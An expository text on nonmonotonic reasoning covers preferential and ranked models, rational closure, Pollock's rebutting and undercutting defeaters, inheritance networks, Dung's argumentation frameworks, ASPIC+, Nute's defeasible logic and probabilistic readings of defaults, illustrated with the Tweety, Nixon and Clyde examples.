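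In a preferential model, a reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin considers the most normal penguin situations instead of the most normal bird situations. The normality ordering stays the same, and "birds fly" remains true. The conclusion about Tweety changes because the most normal penguin situations are not among the most normal bird situations.

Logicians require that every situation in which α is true is either one of the most normal such situations or less normal than one of them. Without this condition, every situation in which Tweety is a bird could have a more normal one below it, without end. There would then be no most normal ones, and any β would vacuously hold in all of them. Finite models always meet this condition.

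A two-part conditional can also express a distinction that an abnormality predicate cannot. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990) compares two statements about birds. The first, that normally a bird either is not a penguin or flies, is true because birds normally fly. The second, that penguins normally fly, is false. The two statements become logically equivalent when written with an abnormality predicate. They differ in a preferential model because the first concerns the most normal birds and the second the most normal penguins.

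### Six rules

Kraus and colleagues then asked which rules any sensible set of such conditionals should obey. Their main system has six rules. The examples for the last three rules are theirs. Fireball is a racehorse.

| Rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | α ⇒ α | If it is raining, normally it is raining. |
| Left logical equivalence | If α and β are logically equivalent and α ⇒ γ, then β ⇒ γ | If wet and windy nights are normally quiet, so are windy and wet ones. |
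| Right weakening | If α ⇒ β and β logically implies γ, then α ⇒ γ | If birds normally fly and sing, they normally fly. |
| Cut | If α ⇒ β and α ∧ β ⇒ γ, then α ⇒ γ | We expect rain tonight, and if it rains, Fireball should win tomorrow. So Fireball should win. |
| Cautious monotony | If α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ, then α ∧ β ⇒ γ | We expect rain tonight, and we expect Fireball to win. So if it does rain, Fireball should still win. |
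| Or | If α ⇒ γ and β ⇒ γ, then α ∨ β ⇒ γ | The party will be great if John comes, and great if Cathy comes. So it will be great if at least one of them comes. |

Cut and cautious monotony together let a reasoner reuse conclusions as premises, as mathematicians do with lemmas. Suppose α ⇒ β. By cautious monotony, adding β to the premises loses no conclusions, and by cut it creates no new ones, so α and α ∧ β have the same default consequences. For the same reason, observing that β is true, as expected, doesn't change the reasoner's conclusions.

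Both rules hold in preferential models because, if β is true in all the most normal α-situations, these are also the most normal situations in which α and β are both true. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that someone may reject cut on the grounds that a conclusion is never as secure as its premises. Indeed, both rules can fail if α ⇒ β means only that β's probability is above some fixed threshold.

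By their representation theorem, a set of conditionals obeys all six rules if and only if some preferential model makes exactly those conditionals true. To prove that the conditionals true in a preferential model obey the rules, we check each rule. For the rule Or, suppose γ is true in all the most normal α-situations and all the most normal β-situations. Take a most normal situation in which α or β is true. If α is true in it, it is also a most normal α-situation, so γ is true, and the same goes for β. The converse is harder to prove and more surprising, since it means that anyone whose conclusions obey the six rules reasons as if consulting an ordering of situations.

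The theorem does not prove that defaults are about normality. A semantics based on very high probabilities yields the same six rules, and Kraus and colleagues mainly studied the rules themselves, using the models only as a technical tool.

The rules also let a reasoner derive new defaults from old ones, which Reiter's logic does not. For example, "penguins are birds", "penguins do not fly" and "birds fly" together imply that birds are normally not penguins. The most normal birds fly, but if one of them were a penguin, it would also be one of the most normal penguins and so would not fly.

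Some familiar rules have to be left out. Transitivity would lead from "penguins are birds" and "birds fly" to "penguins fly". Contraposition, which turns α ⇒ β into ¬β ⇒ ¬α, causes a less obvious problem because it restores full monotonicity. Suppose β ⇒ γ, and α logically implies β. Contraposition gives ¬γ ⇒ ¬β, right weakening gives ¬γ ⇒ ¬α, and a second contraposition gives α ⇒ γ, so any default about birds would also apply to every kind of bird.

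### Two rules that default logic breaks

A sceptical reasoner who uses Reiter's logic can violate cautious monotony, even with normal defaults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an abstract example with two defaults, which we can read as being about whether Ann and Bob are at home:

: annHome / annHome

annHome ∨ bobHome : ¬annHome / ¬annHome

With no facts, the first default supports the conclusion that Ann is at home. It follows that Ann or Bob is at home, which satisfies the second default's prerequisite, but that default cannot apply because its consistency condition contradicts the belief that Ann is at home. There is no other extension, because without the first default nothing supports the second one's prerequisite. The reasoner therefore concludes both that Ann is at home and that Ann or Bob is.

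If we now add "Ann or Bob is at home" as a fact, the second default no longer depends on the first for its prerequisite, so there is a second extension, in which Ann is out. The sceptical reasoner had already concluded the added fact, yet must now give up the belief that Ann is at home. A credulous reasoner violates cut instead, by gaining the conclusion that Ann is out.

Default logic also breaks the rule Or, so it does not allow reasoning by cases. Suppose that Smith is either Amish or Quaker, and that both groups are normally pacifist:

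Amish(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

Quaker(x) : pacifist(x) / pacifist(x)

The reasoner must believe that Smith is Amish to apply the first default and that he is a Quaker to apply the second. The facts support neither belief, so the only extension contains nothing about pacifism. Yet the reasoner would call Smith a pacifist on learning which group he belongs to, whichever it is.

One repair is to drop the prerequisites and assume by default that if Smith is Amish he is a pacifist, and that if he is a Quaker he is a pacifist. Both assumptions are consistent with the facts, so it follows that Smith is a pacifist. But this loses the distinction between the two statements about penguins. "Normally, a bird either is not a penguin or flies" would become a default with no prerequisite, and the reasoner could use it to conclude that a penguin flies.

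A defender of Reiter can reply that these rules are requirements on a consequence relation, and that default logic was never meant to define one. Kraus and colleagues concede that this is true of some of the early systems. They also say that the rule Or is wrong if α ⇒ β is read as "if α is all I know, it is sensible to suppose β". For example, if a coin was sealed in a box and all I know is that it shows heads, someone has presumably opened the box. The same goes for tails. But knowing only that it shows heads or tails gives me no reason to think that anyone has opened the box.

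Kraus and colleagues answer that the premise in such cases is really "I know that it shows heads", and that the formula should include the "I know". This answer seems right for Smith. Whether he is a pacifist depends on what he is, not on what anyone knows about him, so not knowing which group he belongs to should not block the conclusion.

The reply is a stronger answer to the objection about Ann and Bob. At first, the only support for "Ann or Bob is at home" was that Ann was, but later the sentence had independent support. A rule of inference may reasonably treat these cases differently. However, a program that uses such rules and stores its conclusions with its facts must keep track of which are which.

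### Facts that should make no difference

The six rules are safe but weak. They do not let us infer from "birds fly" that green birds fly, because in some preferential models that satisfy the default, green birds are abnormal and flightless. In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), Lehmann and Magidor took this as a reason to look for a stronger form of inference. If nothing is known about how colour affects flight, it is sensible to assume that colour has no effect.

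They proposed a seventh rule, rational monotony:

if α ⇒ γ, and it is not the case that α ⇒ ¬β, then α ∧ β ⇒ γ.

Under cautious monotony, a reasoner keeps a conclusion after learning something they expected. Under rational monotony, they also keep it after learning something they had no expectation about either way. Suppose we expect a party to be great, but do not expect it to be great if Peter comes. Rational monotony then requires us to expect Peter to stay away, because our confidence in the party would make no sense if we thought he might well come.

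Lehmann and Magidor proved that a set of conditionals obeys all seven rules if and only if it comes from a ranked model, which arranges situations in levels so that any two are either on the same level or one is more normal than the other. In an ordinary preferential model, by contrast, one situation can be more normal than another while a third can't be compared with either.

Robert Stalnaker gave a counterexample to rational monotony in 1994. Suppose we believe by default that Verdi was Italian and that Bizet and Satie were French. We then learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. We no longer know whether they were Italian or French, but we still conclude that Satie was French. Since Verdi may have been French, we also stop believing that he and Satie came from different countries. Now we learn that Verdi and Satie were compatriots too. By rational monotony, we must go on believing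 that Satie was French, because we did not believe that the new information was false. But we know only that the three shared a nationality, and Stalnaker thought that we should suspend judgement about which one.

Circumscription, with a separate abnormality for each composer, gives the same answer as Stalnaker. Only Verdi is abnormal if all three were French, while Bizet and Satie are abnormal if all three were Italian. Neither set contains the other, so circumscription leaves both possibilities open. A defender of rational monotony can answer that one surprise is more normal than two, so all three were French. It is debatable whether surprises can be counted this way, and the six rules don't require it.

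Kraus and colleagues describe another failure of circumscription, which is harder to excuse. In their example, things are normally not special, so a reasoner concludes that a certain object is not special. The reasoner would withdraw this conclusion on learning that the object is either both beautiful and special or neither, and also on learning that it is exactly one of the two. One of these must be true, so the reasoner holds a belief that it would give up whichever one it learned. This happens because the special things are minimised while the class of beautiful things is held fixed.

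### Ranking the defaults

Rational monotony alone does not settle whether green birds fly. A reasoner can satisfy it by concluding that they do or by concluding that birds are normally not green. Lehmann and Magidor proved that accepting only the conditionals common to all the permitted sets gives exactly what the first six rules gave, so a reasoner has to choose one set to settle the question.

They chose the one they called rational closure. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes the idea as preferring the ranked models in which as many situations as possible are as plausible as the defaults allow. Green birds then count as normal birds, because no default gives a reason to treat them differently.

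To compute it, a reasoner ranks the defaults by how exceptional their subjects are:

1. Replace each default α ⇒ β with the strict sentence α → β.
2. Test whether each α is consistent with all these sentences together. If it is, the default has rank 0.
3. Set aside the defaults of rank 0 and repeat the test with those that remain. The ones that pass have rank 1, and so on.

The rank of any other sentence is the number of the first round, counting from 0, in which it is consistent with the sentences that remain. The conditional α ⇒ β belongs to the rational closure if α ∧ β has a lower rank than α ∧ ¬β.

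The ranking can be illustrated with four defaults: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. Round 0 uses all four strict sentences. "Tweety is a bird" is consistent with them, since Tweety may be a winged, flying bird that is not a penguin. "Tweety is a penguin" is inconsistent with them, because together they imply that Tweety both flies and does not fly. The two defaults about birds therefore have rank 0, and only the two about penguins remain in round 1. "Tweety is a penguin" is consistent with these, so they have rank 1, and no defaults are left for round 2.

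We can now ask whether Tweety flies, given different facts:

| What is known about Tweety | Rank if Tweety flies | Rank if Tweety does not fly | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0 | 1 | Flies |
| Green bird | 0 | 1 | Flies |
| Penguin | 2 | 1 | Does not fly |
| Green penguin | 2 | 1 | Does not fly |

A flying penguin has rank 2 because it contradicts "penguins do not fly", which remains until round 2. A flightless penguin contradicts only "birds fly", which is removed after round 0. The default about penguins therefore takes priority. This priority follows from the four defaults themselves, whereas in circumscription or Reiter's logic a designer would have to add it by hand. Whether the default about the narrower class should always take priority is a separate dispute. As a side effect, the method no longer supports the conclusion that penguins have wings.

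If no default passes the test in some round, the remaining subjects never receive a rank, and the reasoner treats them as impossible. This happens to ravens if the defaults are "ravens fly" and "ravens do not fly". This treatment also allows strict generalisations to be written in the same notation. "All penguins are birds" becomes a conditional from "Tweety is a penguin and not a bird" to a contradiction, and this conditional remains in every round.

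Judea Pearl arrived at the same system from a probabilistic reading of defaults and called it System Z. Every step is an ordinary consistency test, which is part of the system's appeal. Each round removes at least one default or ends the process, so n defaults need at most n rounds.

Lehmann and Magidor held that any reasonable system should accept at least the conclusions that rational closure gives, though they did not claim that it suits every purpose. Reiter and Criscuolo's example of high-school dropouts is a difficulty for this view. Given only that dropouts are normally adults and that adults are normally employed, both defaults have rank 0, and the rational closure includes the unwanted conclusion "dropouts are normally employed". As before, adding the default that adults are normally not dropouts solves the problem, because dropouts then have rank 1 and "adults are employed" no longer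 applies to them, but people will not always supply such a default. Without it, rational closure treats leaving school early as irrelevant to employment, just as it treats a bird's colour as irrelevant to flight, and the logic provides no way to distinguish the two cases.

### Typical cases or presumptions?

In *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, Daniel Lehmann later argued that people mean two different things by a default, and that rational closure captures only one of them. The prototypical reading is "typical birds fly", and the presumptive reading is "presume that a bird flies unless there is evidence to the contrary". The two readings are much the same for a single default but may differ when several defaults are combined.

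Suppose Anne and Phil each normally come to parties, and we learn that at least one of them is staying away tonight. On the prototypical reading, tonight is not a typical night, so neither default applies and we have no opinion on whether either is coming. Rational closure gives this answer. On the presumptive reading, we give up only as much as the evidence requires, so we presume that exactly one of them is coming.

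Lehmann thought Reiter had intended the presumptive reading, and designed another logic for it, the lexicographic closure. It keeps the ranks of the rational closure but compares situations by how many defaults they violate, starting with the highest rank. The result obeys rational monotony and allows reasoning by cases, and Lehmann held that it makes Reiter's non-normal defaults unnecessary. Unlike the rational closure, it lets us conclude that penguins have wings, because a wingless, flightless penguin violates one more default than a winged, flightless one. For the same reason, it lets us conclude that Stalnaker's three composers are all French.

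Counting violated defaults also has drawbacks. Suppose that Anne, Phil and Frank each normally come to parties, and that tonight either Frank is away or both Anne and Phil are. The lexicographic closure implies that Frank is away, since this violates one default instead of two. If a single default, "Anne and Phil both come", replaced the two separate ones, there would be a tie and no conclusion. Lehmann acknowledged that the method is sensitive to how the defaults are written. Under this method, the default that adults are normally not dropouts also no longer blocks the conclusion that dropouts normally have jobs, because an unemployed dropout violates one more default than an employed one.

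Rational closure remains the usual starting point, and recent work applies it to ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the classes in a field and the relations between them. *Tractable Reasoning and Conjunctive Query Answering for Defeasible DL-Lite under Rational Closure* (Casini and Straccia, 2026) adds statements of the form "usually, a B is also an A" to DL-Lite, a family of deliberately simple ontology languages for querying large databases. The method builds on existing reasoners for strict ontologies and rewrites a user's question into a set of ordinary database queries that take the defaults into account.

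When defaults are added to DL-Lite, answering a fixed question over a fixed ontology provably stays in AC⁰, the same very low complexity class as without defaults, however large the database grows. The defaults also yield a single set of conclusions about the individuals in the database, which other ontology languages do not guarantee under rational closure. Both results depend on how little DL-Lite can express. For instance, its simplest version allows only a single basic class on the left of a "usually" statement, so it cannot directly state a default about things that are both Quakers and Republicans.

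## Defaults as reasons that can be defeated

In Chisholm's example of the object that looks red, the fact that a red lamp is shining on it is no evidence that the object has some other colour. Pollock (2001) notes in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* that red objects look red in red light too. Learning about the lamp removes the support for believing that the object is red without supporting the belief that it is not, and Pollock's theory depends on this difference.

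### Two ways to defeat a reason

For Pollock, reasoning means constructing arguments, and reasons are the links in them. A conclusive reason logically entails its conclusion. A prima facie reason only creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, and a consideration that overturns the presumption is a defeater. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, allows two kinds:

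- a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that Q is false;
- an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that, in the circumstances, P would be true only if Q were true.

A reliable friend's statement that the object is blue is a rebutting defeater, and the red lamp is an undercutting one. Rebuttal works in both directions, because the object's red appearance also counts against the friend's statement, but undercutting usually works in only one, because that appearance is no evidence about the lamp.

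Reiter gives "birds fly" its own rule. Pollock uses much more general rules for perception, memory, induction, the persistence of facts over time, and what he calls the statistical syllogism, which leads from "most A's are B's" and "this is an A" to "this is a B". "Most birds fly" is then an ordinary premise, which observation can support or refute. This explains why "birds fly" is a better guide than "birds are green", which default logic does not explain. It also gives no reason to expect a particular duck to lay eggs, since most ducks do not. The presumption of innocence fits less well, since a court does not infer it from the premise that most defendants are innocent.

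Pollock did not think that experience could teach us the general rules themselves. Prakken and Horty's *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* quotes a passage in which he argues that anyone who tried to establish by induction that red-looking things are red would have to collect the instances by looking at them.

### Defeat and recovery

A defeated argument can be reinstated if its defeater is itself defeated. In Pollock's example, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that they are not, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert may still be right by accident, but his word is no longer a strong reason to doubt the conclusion, so it is again reasonable to believe that all swans are white.

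A belief is justified if it rests on an argument that survives all the reasoning done so far. It is warranted if it rests on one that would survive all possible relevant reasoning from the same evidence. A justified belief can therefore become unjustified through further reasoning, even without new evidence.

To work out which arguments survive, Pollock needed a procedure. He devised one in 1979, but, being ignorant of AI, "did not think anyone would be interested", and published it only in the following decade. Prakken and Horty's version of the Tweety example has three arguments:

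- F: Tweety looks like a penguin, so Tweety is a penguin and therefore a bird. Nine out of ten observed birds fly, so most birds fly, and so does Tweety.
- N: Tweety is a penguin, and an ornithologist says that most penguins cannot fly, so Tweety cannot fly.
- U: Tweety is a penguin, penguins are a kind of bird, and most penguins cannot fly, so the statistic about birds is no guide to Tweety.

F and N rebut each other, and U undercuts F. In the 1987 procedure, every argument that does not defeat itself is "in" at level 0. At each later level, an argument is in if no argument that was in at the previous level defeats it. Only U is in at level 1, because F and N defeat each other. At level 2, N is in again, since its only defeater, F, was not in at level 1. Nothing changes after that, so the reasoner accepts U and N and concludes that Tweety cannot fly. The narrower class wins here because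 of a special undercutting defeater for statistics. Pollock rejected any general rule that more specific defaults win.

### Arguments that undercut themselves

Robert says the elephant beside him looks pink, which is a reason to believe it is pink. But Robert's colour vision becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. So if the elephant is pink, Robert's report is no reason to think so, and the argument undercuts itself. Pollock held that we should believe that Robert made the report but not that the elephant is pink.

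The 1987 procedure excludes such arguments at level 0, so they can never affect other arguments. Prakken and Horty explain why this was a mistake. Suppose a witness, John, says that he is not credible. We can infer that John is not credible, and from this that his word is no reason to believe anything he says. The complete argument undercuts its own first step, so the procedure excludes it. But then nothing is left to defeat the first step alone, so the procedure accepts John's word that he is not credible, and if he also says that the suspect hit the victim, it accepts that too.

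In 1994 Pollock replaced the levels with a way of labelling the steps of arguments as "in" or "out". Premises are in. Any other step is in exactly when all the steps it rests on are in and all its defeaters are out, and it is out exactly when it rests on a step that is out or has a defeater that is in. A reasoner labels as many steps as these rules allow and believes only the steps that are in under every such labelling.

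"The elephant is pink" cannot get a label. If it were in, its own undercutting defeater would also be in, so it would have to be out. If it were out, the defeater would also be out, so it would have to be in. "John is not credible" cannot get a label either. Because it is not out, John's claim about the suspect cannot be in, and we do not believe the claim.

### Can default logic express undercutting?

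Normal defaults cannot. The default

looksRed(x) : red(x) / red(x)

still applies under a red lamp, because the lamp does not contradict "x is red". To block it, the reasoner would have to believe that x is not red, and nothing supports that.

It would be wrong, though, to say that default logic as a whole cannot express undercutting. Pollock gave a translation that adds the absence of each defeater as a consistency condition:

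looksRed(x) : red(x), ¬redLight(x) / red(x).

The comma separates two conditions, which the reasoner checks one at a time. If the light is red, the default does not apply, and the theory's only extension correctly leaves the object's colour undecided.

One drawback, as with the rule about dropouts, is that a designer who thinks of another exception, such as tinted glasses, has to rewrite the default. A more general condition, ¬unreliable(x), avoids this. The designer can then state separately that red light makes appearances unreliable, and later add a similar statement about tinted glasses without changing the default. This is much like McCarthy's abnormality predicate, and Pollock also gives a version for circumscription.

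The other cost is harder to avoid. The default is no longer normal, so nothing guarantees an extension. For Robert's elephant, let the facts be looksPink and pink → unreliable, and let the default be

looksPink : pink, ¬unreliable / pink.

If we guess only the facts and what follows from them, both conditions are consistent with the guess, so the default yields "pink", which the guess does not contain. If we guess that the elephant is pink, the guess also contains "unreliable", which blocks the default and leaves "pink" without support. No other guess works either, so the theory has no extension, and as Pollock complains, one self-defeating argument then affects every unrelated conclusion in the theory.

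Combining the two conditions into one, pink ∧ ¬unreliable, solves this case. The facts rule out that combination, so the default never applies. But the problem returns if the step from "pink" to "unreliable" is itself a default. Lukaszewicz's version of default logic always has an extension, but here it gives the wrong one, in which the reasoner concludes that the elephant is pink and then cannot apply the default about Robert's eyesight. So default logic can express undercutting, and it handles the red lamp example well, but it can't deal reliably with arguments that undercut themselves.

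### Paths as arguments

Some AI researchers reached the idea of competing arguments through diagrams called inheritance networks. The nodes stand for individuals and classes, and the links mean "is a" or "is not a". A path from Clyde through "elephant" to "grey thing" amounts to an argument that Clyde is grey.

When defaults led to conflicting conclusions, early programs often chose the one with the shortest path. Touretzky, Horty and Thomason show how this can fail in *A Clash of Intuitions*. In their example, Clyde is a royal elephant, royal elephants are elephants, elephants are grey, and royal elephants are not grey. Adding a direct link from Clyde to "elephant" gives no new information, but it makes the path to "grey" as short as the path to "not grey", so the program can no longer choose correctly.

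In 1990 Horty, Thomason and Touretzky published a definition that does not depend on length. Koons (2025), in *Semantic Inheritance Networks*, sets out its conditions. A single link always stands. A longer path from an individual x, whose last link runs from a class u to a property y, stands only if

1. the path from x to u stands;
2. no direct link says that x lacks y;
3. for every class v that x reaches by a path that stands, and that has a link to "not y", there is a more specific link to y. This link must start from x itself or from a class that comes before v on such a path from x.

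The conditions for a path to "not y" mirror these. The path from Clyde through "elephant" to "grey" fails the third condition, because "royal elephant" links to "not grey" and no earlier class links to "grey". The path to "not grey" meets all the conditions. It conflicts with the link from "elephant" to "grey", but "royal elephant" comes before "elephant" on a path from Clyde. In the Nixon diamond, neither path meets the conditions, so the network supports neither conclusion.

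An inconsistency does limited damage in such a network, because each conclusion needs its own path and doesn't follow from just any contradiction. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these networks allow rebutting defeaters but not undercutting ones. For example, information that a person has poor colour vision cannot block an inference from an elephant's apparent colour to its real colour unless there is also evidence of the real colour. Scott Fahlman's 1979 networks had a link that did something like undercutting, but according to Prakken and Horty, theorists left it out for simplicity. Networks of this kind also violate cut and cautious monotony. A direct link overrides a longer path, so adding a link for a conclusion the network already supports can change other conclusions.

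### Which arguments can stand together

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung separated the problem of choosing between arguments from the problem of constructing them. Dung's framework consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attack which, and it ignores what the arguments are about. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if none of its members attack each other or themselves and it defends all of them. Three kinds of accepted set are standard:

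- The grounded set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. We add whatever the set defends, and repeat until there is nothing to add.
- A preferred set is an admissible set that is not part of a larger one.
- A stable set contains no internal attacks and attacks every argument outside it.

(The procedure for the grounded set assumes a finite number of arguments.) To compare them, take five arguments about the colour of an elephant at a zoo:

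| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The visitor was reading another zoo's catalogue, so the visitor's opinion of this one is worthless. | B |
| B | A visitor says that the catalogue is full of errors, so it is no guide to the elephant's colour. | C |
| C | The catalogue lists the elephant as grey, so it is grey. | D, E |
| D | The keeper says that the elephant is not grey, so it is not grey. | C |
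| E | Robert says that the elephant looks pink, so it is pink, so Robert's colour vision is unreliable. | C, E |

With only A, B and C, all the definitions give the same result. Nothing attacks A, so A is in the grounded set. A attacks B, C's only attacker, so A defends C and C joins the set, reinstated by A. The set {A, C} is also the only preferred set and the only stable one.

Now add D and E. C still has A's help against B, but it has to defend itself against D and E. The results are as follows:

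| Kind of accepted set | Result |
|---|---|
| Grounded | {A} |
| Preferred | {A, C} and {A, D} |
| Stable | {A, C} |

The grounded set contains only A, because A does not defend C against D or D against C. C and D attack each other, so each can defend itself and belongs to a different preferred set. E attacks itself, so it belongs to neither set. The set {A, D} is not stable, because it does not attack E. The keeper's argument does not attack Robert's, because "pink" and "not grey" are compatible.

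On the stable definition, even a sceptical reasoner concludes that the elephant is grey. Without E, Robert's argument, there would be two stable sets, and the sceptic would have no opinion. Adding E therefore settles the dispute in the catalogue's favour, even though nobody should accept E and it supports a different colour. Default logic has the same fault with self-defeating arguments, and this fault is a good reason to prefer one of the other two definitions when such arguments can occur.

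Every framework has exactly one grounded set and at least one preferred set. Every stable set is preferred, but there may be no stable set at all. If no chain of attacks loops or goes on forever, the three definitions give the same set. The definitions also match Pollock's theories, although he never used Dung's framework. Dung proved that Pollock's 1987 procedure yields the grounded set when no argument defeats itself, and Hadassa Jakobovits proved that Pollock's 1994 labelling corresponds to the preferred sets.

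Reinstatement is open to doubt. *A Skeptic's Menagerie*, by Touretzky, Thomason and Horty, uses the case of a chicken with a jet pack. Birds fly, but chickens do not, so the argument that this chicken flies because it is a bird fails. The jet pack then defeats the argument that it does not fly, which reinstates the argument that it flies because it is a bird. The chicken does fly, but because of the jet pack. Pollock's theory avoids this result because the fact that most chickens do not fly undercuts the inference from "most birds fly", and the jet pack does not remove that defeater.

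### Where the attacks come from

ASPIC+, which Henry Prakken presented in 2010, supplies what Dung left out. It constructs arguments from premises by chaining strict and defeasible rules, and works out the attacks from their structure. For example, the sign on a cage reads "budgerigar", so Tweety, the animal inside, is a budgerigar. All budgerigars are birds, so Tweety is a bird. Birds fly, so Tweety flies. An opponent can attack this argument in three ways:

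- Undermining attacks a premise. The sign actually reads "penguin".
- Undercutting attacks a defeasible step. The keepers have been moving the signs around, so a sign is no guide to what is in the cage.
- Rebutting attacks the conclusion of a defeasible step. Tweety has a broken wing, and birds with broken wings do not fly.

The step from "budgerigar" to "bird" is strict, so no one can attack it directly. An opponent who denies that Tweety is a bird has to attack something earlier. Pollock had no counterpart to undermining, because his interest was in what a reasoner can infer from a consistent body of information. (Some authors confusingly use "undercut" for an attack on a premise.)

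A designer can also rank the rules and premises so that a weak argument fails to defeat a strong one. Theorists disagree about whether an argument's strength depends on its last defeasible step or its weakest one. Given the resulting defeats, Dung's definitions determine which sets of arguments are accepted.

The three attacks correspond well to questions people ask about everyday arguments. When someone appeals to an expert, we may ask whether the expert made the claim, whether the expert is honest, and whether other experts disagree. The first doubt undermines the argument, the second undercuts it, and the third rebuts it. Prakken and Horty see this as a way to formalise the philosopher Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of argument, each with a list of critical questions.

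### Nute's defeasible logic

Donald Nute's defeasible logic also weighs rules for a conclusion against rules for its opposite, but it does so inside the definition of a proof, without first assembling a graph of arguments. It has three kinds of rule. Strict rules (→) have no exceptions, and defeasible rules (⇒) support a conclusion that other rules can block. The third kind, which Nute calls a defeater (⇝), can block a conclusion but never establish one. For example:

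penguin(x) → bird(x)

bird(x) ⇒ flies(x)

penguin(x) ⇒ ¬flies(x)

injured(x) ⇝ ¬flies(x)

The designer gives the third rule priority over the second. The last rule means that an injured bird might not fly, but an injury alone is not enough to conclude that it doesn't.

In a widely used version of the logic, a reasoner may conclude q if q follows from the facts by strict rules alone. Otherwise, the reasoner may conclude q if all of these conditions hold:

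1. There is a strict or defeasible rule for q whose conditions the reasoner can already conclude.
2. The opposite, ¬q, does not follow from the facts by strict rules alone.
3. For each rule for ¬q, including defeaters, either the reasoner can show that one of its conditions is not provable, or some strict or defeasible rule for q applies and has priority over it.

Suppose we know only that Tweety is a bird. The second rule supports "Tweety flies", and no strict rule yields the opposite. Two rules support "Tweety does not fly", but one requires that Tweety be a penguin and the other that Tweety be injured, and we can prove neither. All three conditions hold, so we conclude that Tweety flies.

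If we learn that Tweety is injured, the last rule applies and no rule for flying has priority over it. The third condition then fails, so we can no longer conclude that Tweety flies. We cannot conclude that Tweety doesn't fly either, because a defeater cannot satisfy the first condition. If we also learn that Tweety is a penguin, the third rule supports "Tweety does not fly". The only opposing rule, the one about birds, has lower priority, so we now conclude that Tweety doesn't fly.

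Unlike Reiter's logic, this procedure does not require guessing the final set of beliefs. When opposing rules tie, neither conclusion can be proved. By default, the tie does not make later conclusions ambiguous, a policy known as ambiguity blocking.

Nute's defeaters resemble Pollock's undercutting defeaters, but they block more inferences. If we write the red lamp as redLight(x) ⇝ ¬red(x), it blocks the inference from the object's appearance to its being red. It also blocks every other inference that the object is red, such as one from the paint manufacturer's label, unless the designer gives that inference priority over the defeater. In Pollock's theory, the lamp affects only the inference from appearance.

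Many versions of defeasible logic have appeared since Nute's 1994 paper. According to the documentation for Flora-2, a logic programming system, they differ in subtle ways hidden in the details of their proof theories. Flora-2 therefore lets users write their own conditions for when one rule defeats another, and use different conditions in different parts of a program.

### Is there a standard beyond intuition?

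Spohn (2002), in *A Brief Comparison of Pollock's Defeasible Reasoning and Ranking Functions*, objects that Pollock has no way to tell which of the many available variants is correct, apart from intuitions about what a reasonable person would believe in each case. Spohn compares the theory to the early days of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. C. I. Lewis proposed several lists of axioms, but nobody could check independently whether a list was correct or complete until Saul Kripke and others worked out what the axioms were about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the objection applies equally to inheritance networks and default logic.

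Pollock would not have denied the charge, because he held that the "ultimate test" of such a theory is whether it endorses the reasoning that people find intuitively right. He revised the theory several times when it failed that test, so the intuitions did at least constrain it.

A better reply is that general requirements can expose a fault without relying on intuitions about the particular case. The computer scientists Caminada and Amgoud proposed that anyone who accepts some conclusions should also accept whatever follows from them by strict rules. Pollock's 1987 theory violates this requirement. It lets us conclude that John is not credible, but not that his word is no reason to believe him, even though the second follows from the first by a strict rule. Someone with no opinion about such witnesses could still see the fault. In *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, Billington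 (2026) proposes seventeen principles for logics that reason from facts and defeasible statements, but he motivates several of them with examples, so the choice of principles still depends partly on intuition.

The requirement about strict rules also leaves some disputes open. Suppose Albert and Bob each call the other unreliable, and Albert and Donald disagree about whether the suspect hit the victim. On Pollock's 1994 theory, we should believe neither Albert nor Donald about the suspect. Now suppose instead that Albert calls Bob unreliable, Bob calls Carole unreliable, and Carole calls Albert unreliable. This circle has no consistent labelling, so Albert's testimony can never be labelled "in", and on the same theory we should believe Donald. Pollock came to think it absurd that the number of people in the circle should matter, and revised the theory again in 2009. The computer scientist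 Trevor Bench-Capon disagreed, arguing that a circle of two is a dilemma while a circle of three is a paradox. Pollock has only an intuition to set against Bench-Capon's, which is the situation Spohn complained about.

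## Defaults as claims of high probability

Spohn wanted a standard for defeasible reasoning that does not depend on intuition, and probability is an obvious candidate. In the simplest version, "A's are normally B's" means that the probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is at least some threshold, such as 0.9. For a bird picked at random, P(flies | bird) is the proportion of birds that fly. Pollock also uses such proportions, but only as premises for concluding that Tweety flies. On the probabilistic view, the default is itself the claim about probability, so we can check it by counting birds.

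### A thousand birds

Suppose there are 1,000 birds, of which 10 are penguins. No penguin flies, and every other bird does. Then P(flies | bird) is 990/1,000, or 0.99, and P(does not fly | penguin) is 1. "Birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" both pass the threshold without contradicting each other, because the first is about all 1,000 birds and the second is about only the 10 penguins.

When a reasoner learns that Tweety is a penguin, the relevant group shrinks from the 1,000 birds to the 10 penguins, and the probability that Tweety flies drops from 0.99 to 0. Conditional probability is therefore nonmonotonic without a consistency condition, an abnormality predicate or a rule that the narrower class takes precedence.

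### Why high probabilities do not chain

Combining defaults can produce a conclusion that is too improbable to be a default itself. Suppose that rain has a probability of 0.9, and that if it rains, the racehorse Fireball has a 0.9 probability of winning. The probability that it rains and Fireball wins is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The horse may have no chance on dry ground, so the premises guarantee only a 0.81 probability that Fireball will win. Both premises meet a threshold of 0.9, but the conclusion may not. After seven such steps, the guaranteed probability is below 0.5.

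Even this guarantee holds only if the second probability is conditional on A as well as B. *Probability Logic* (2019) points out that if we know only P(B | A) and P(C | B), then P(C | A) can be anything from 0 to 1. For example, even if all penguins are birds and 99% of birds fly, no penguins fly.

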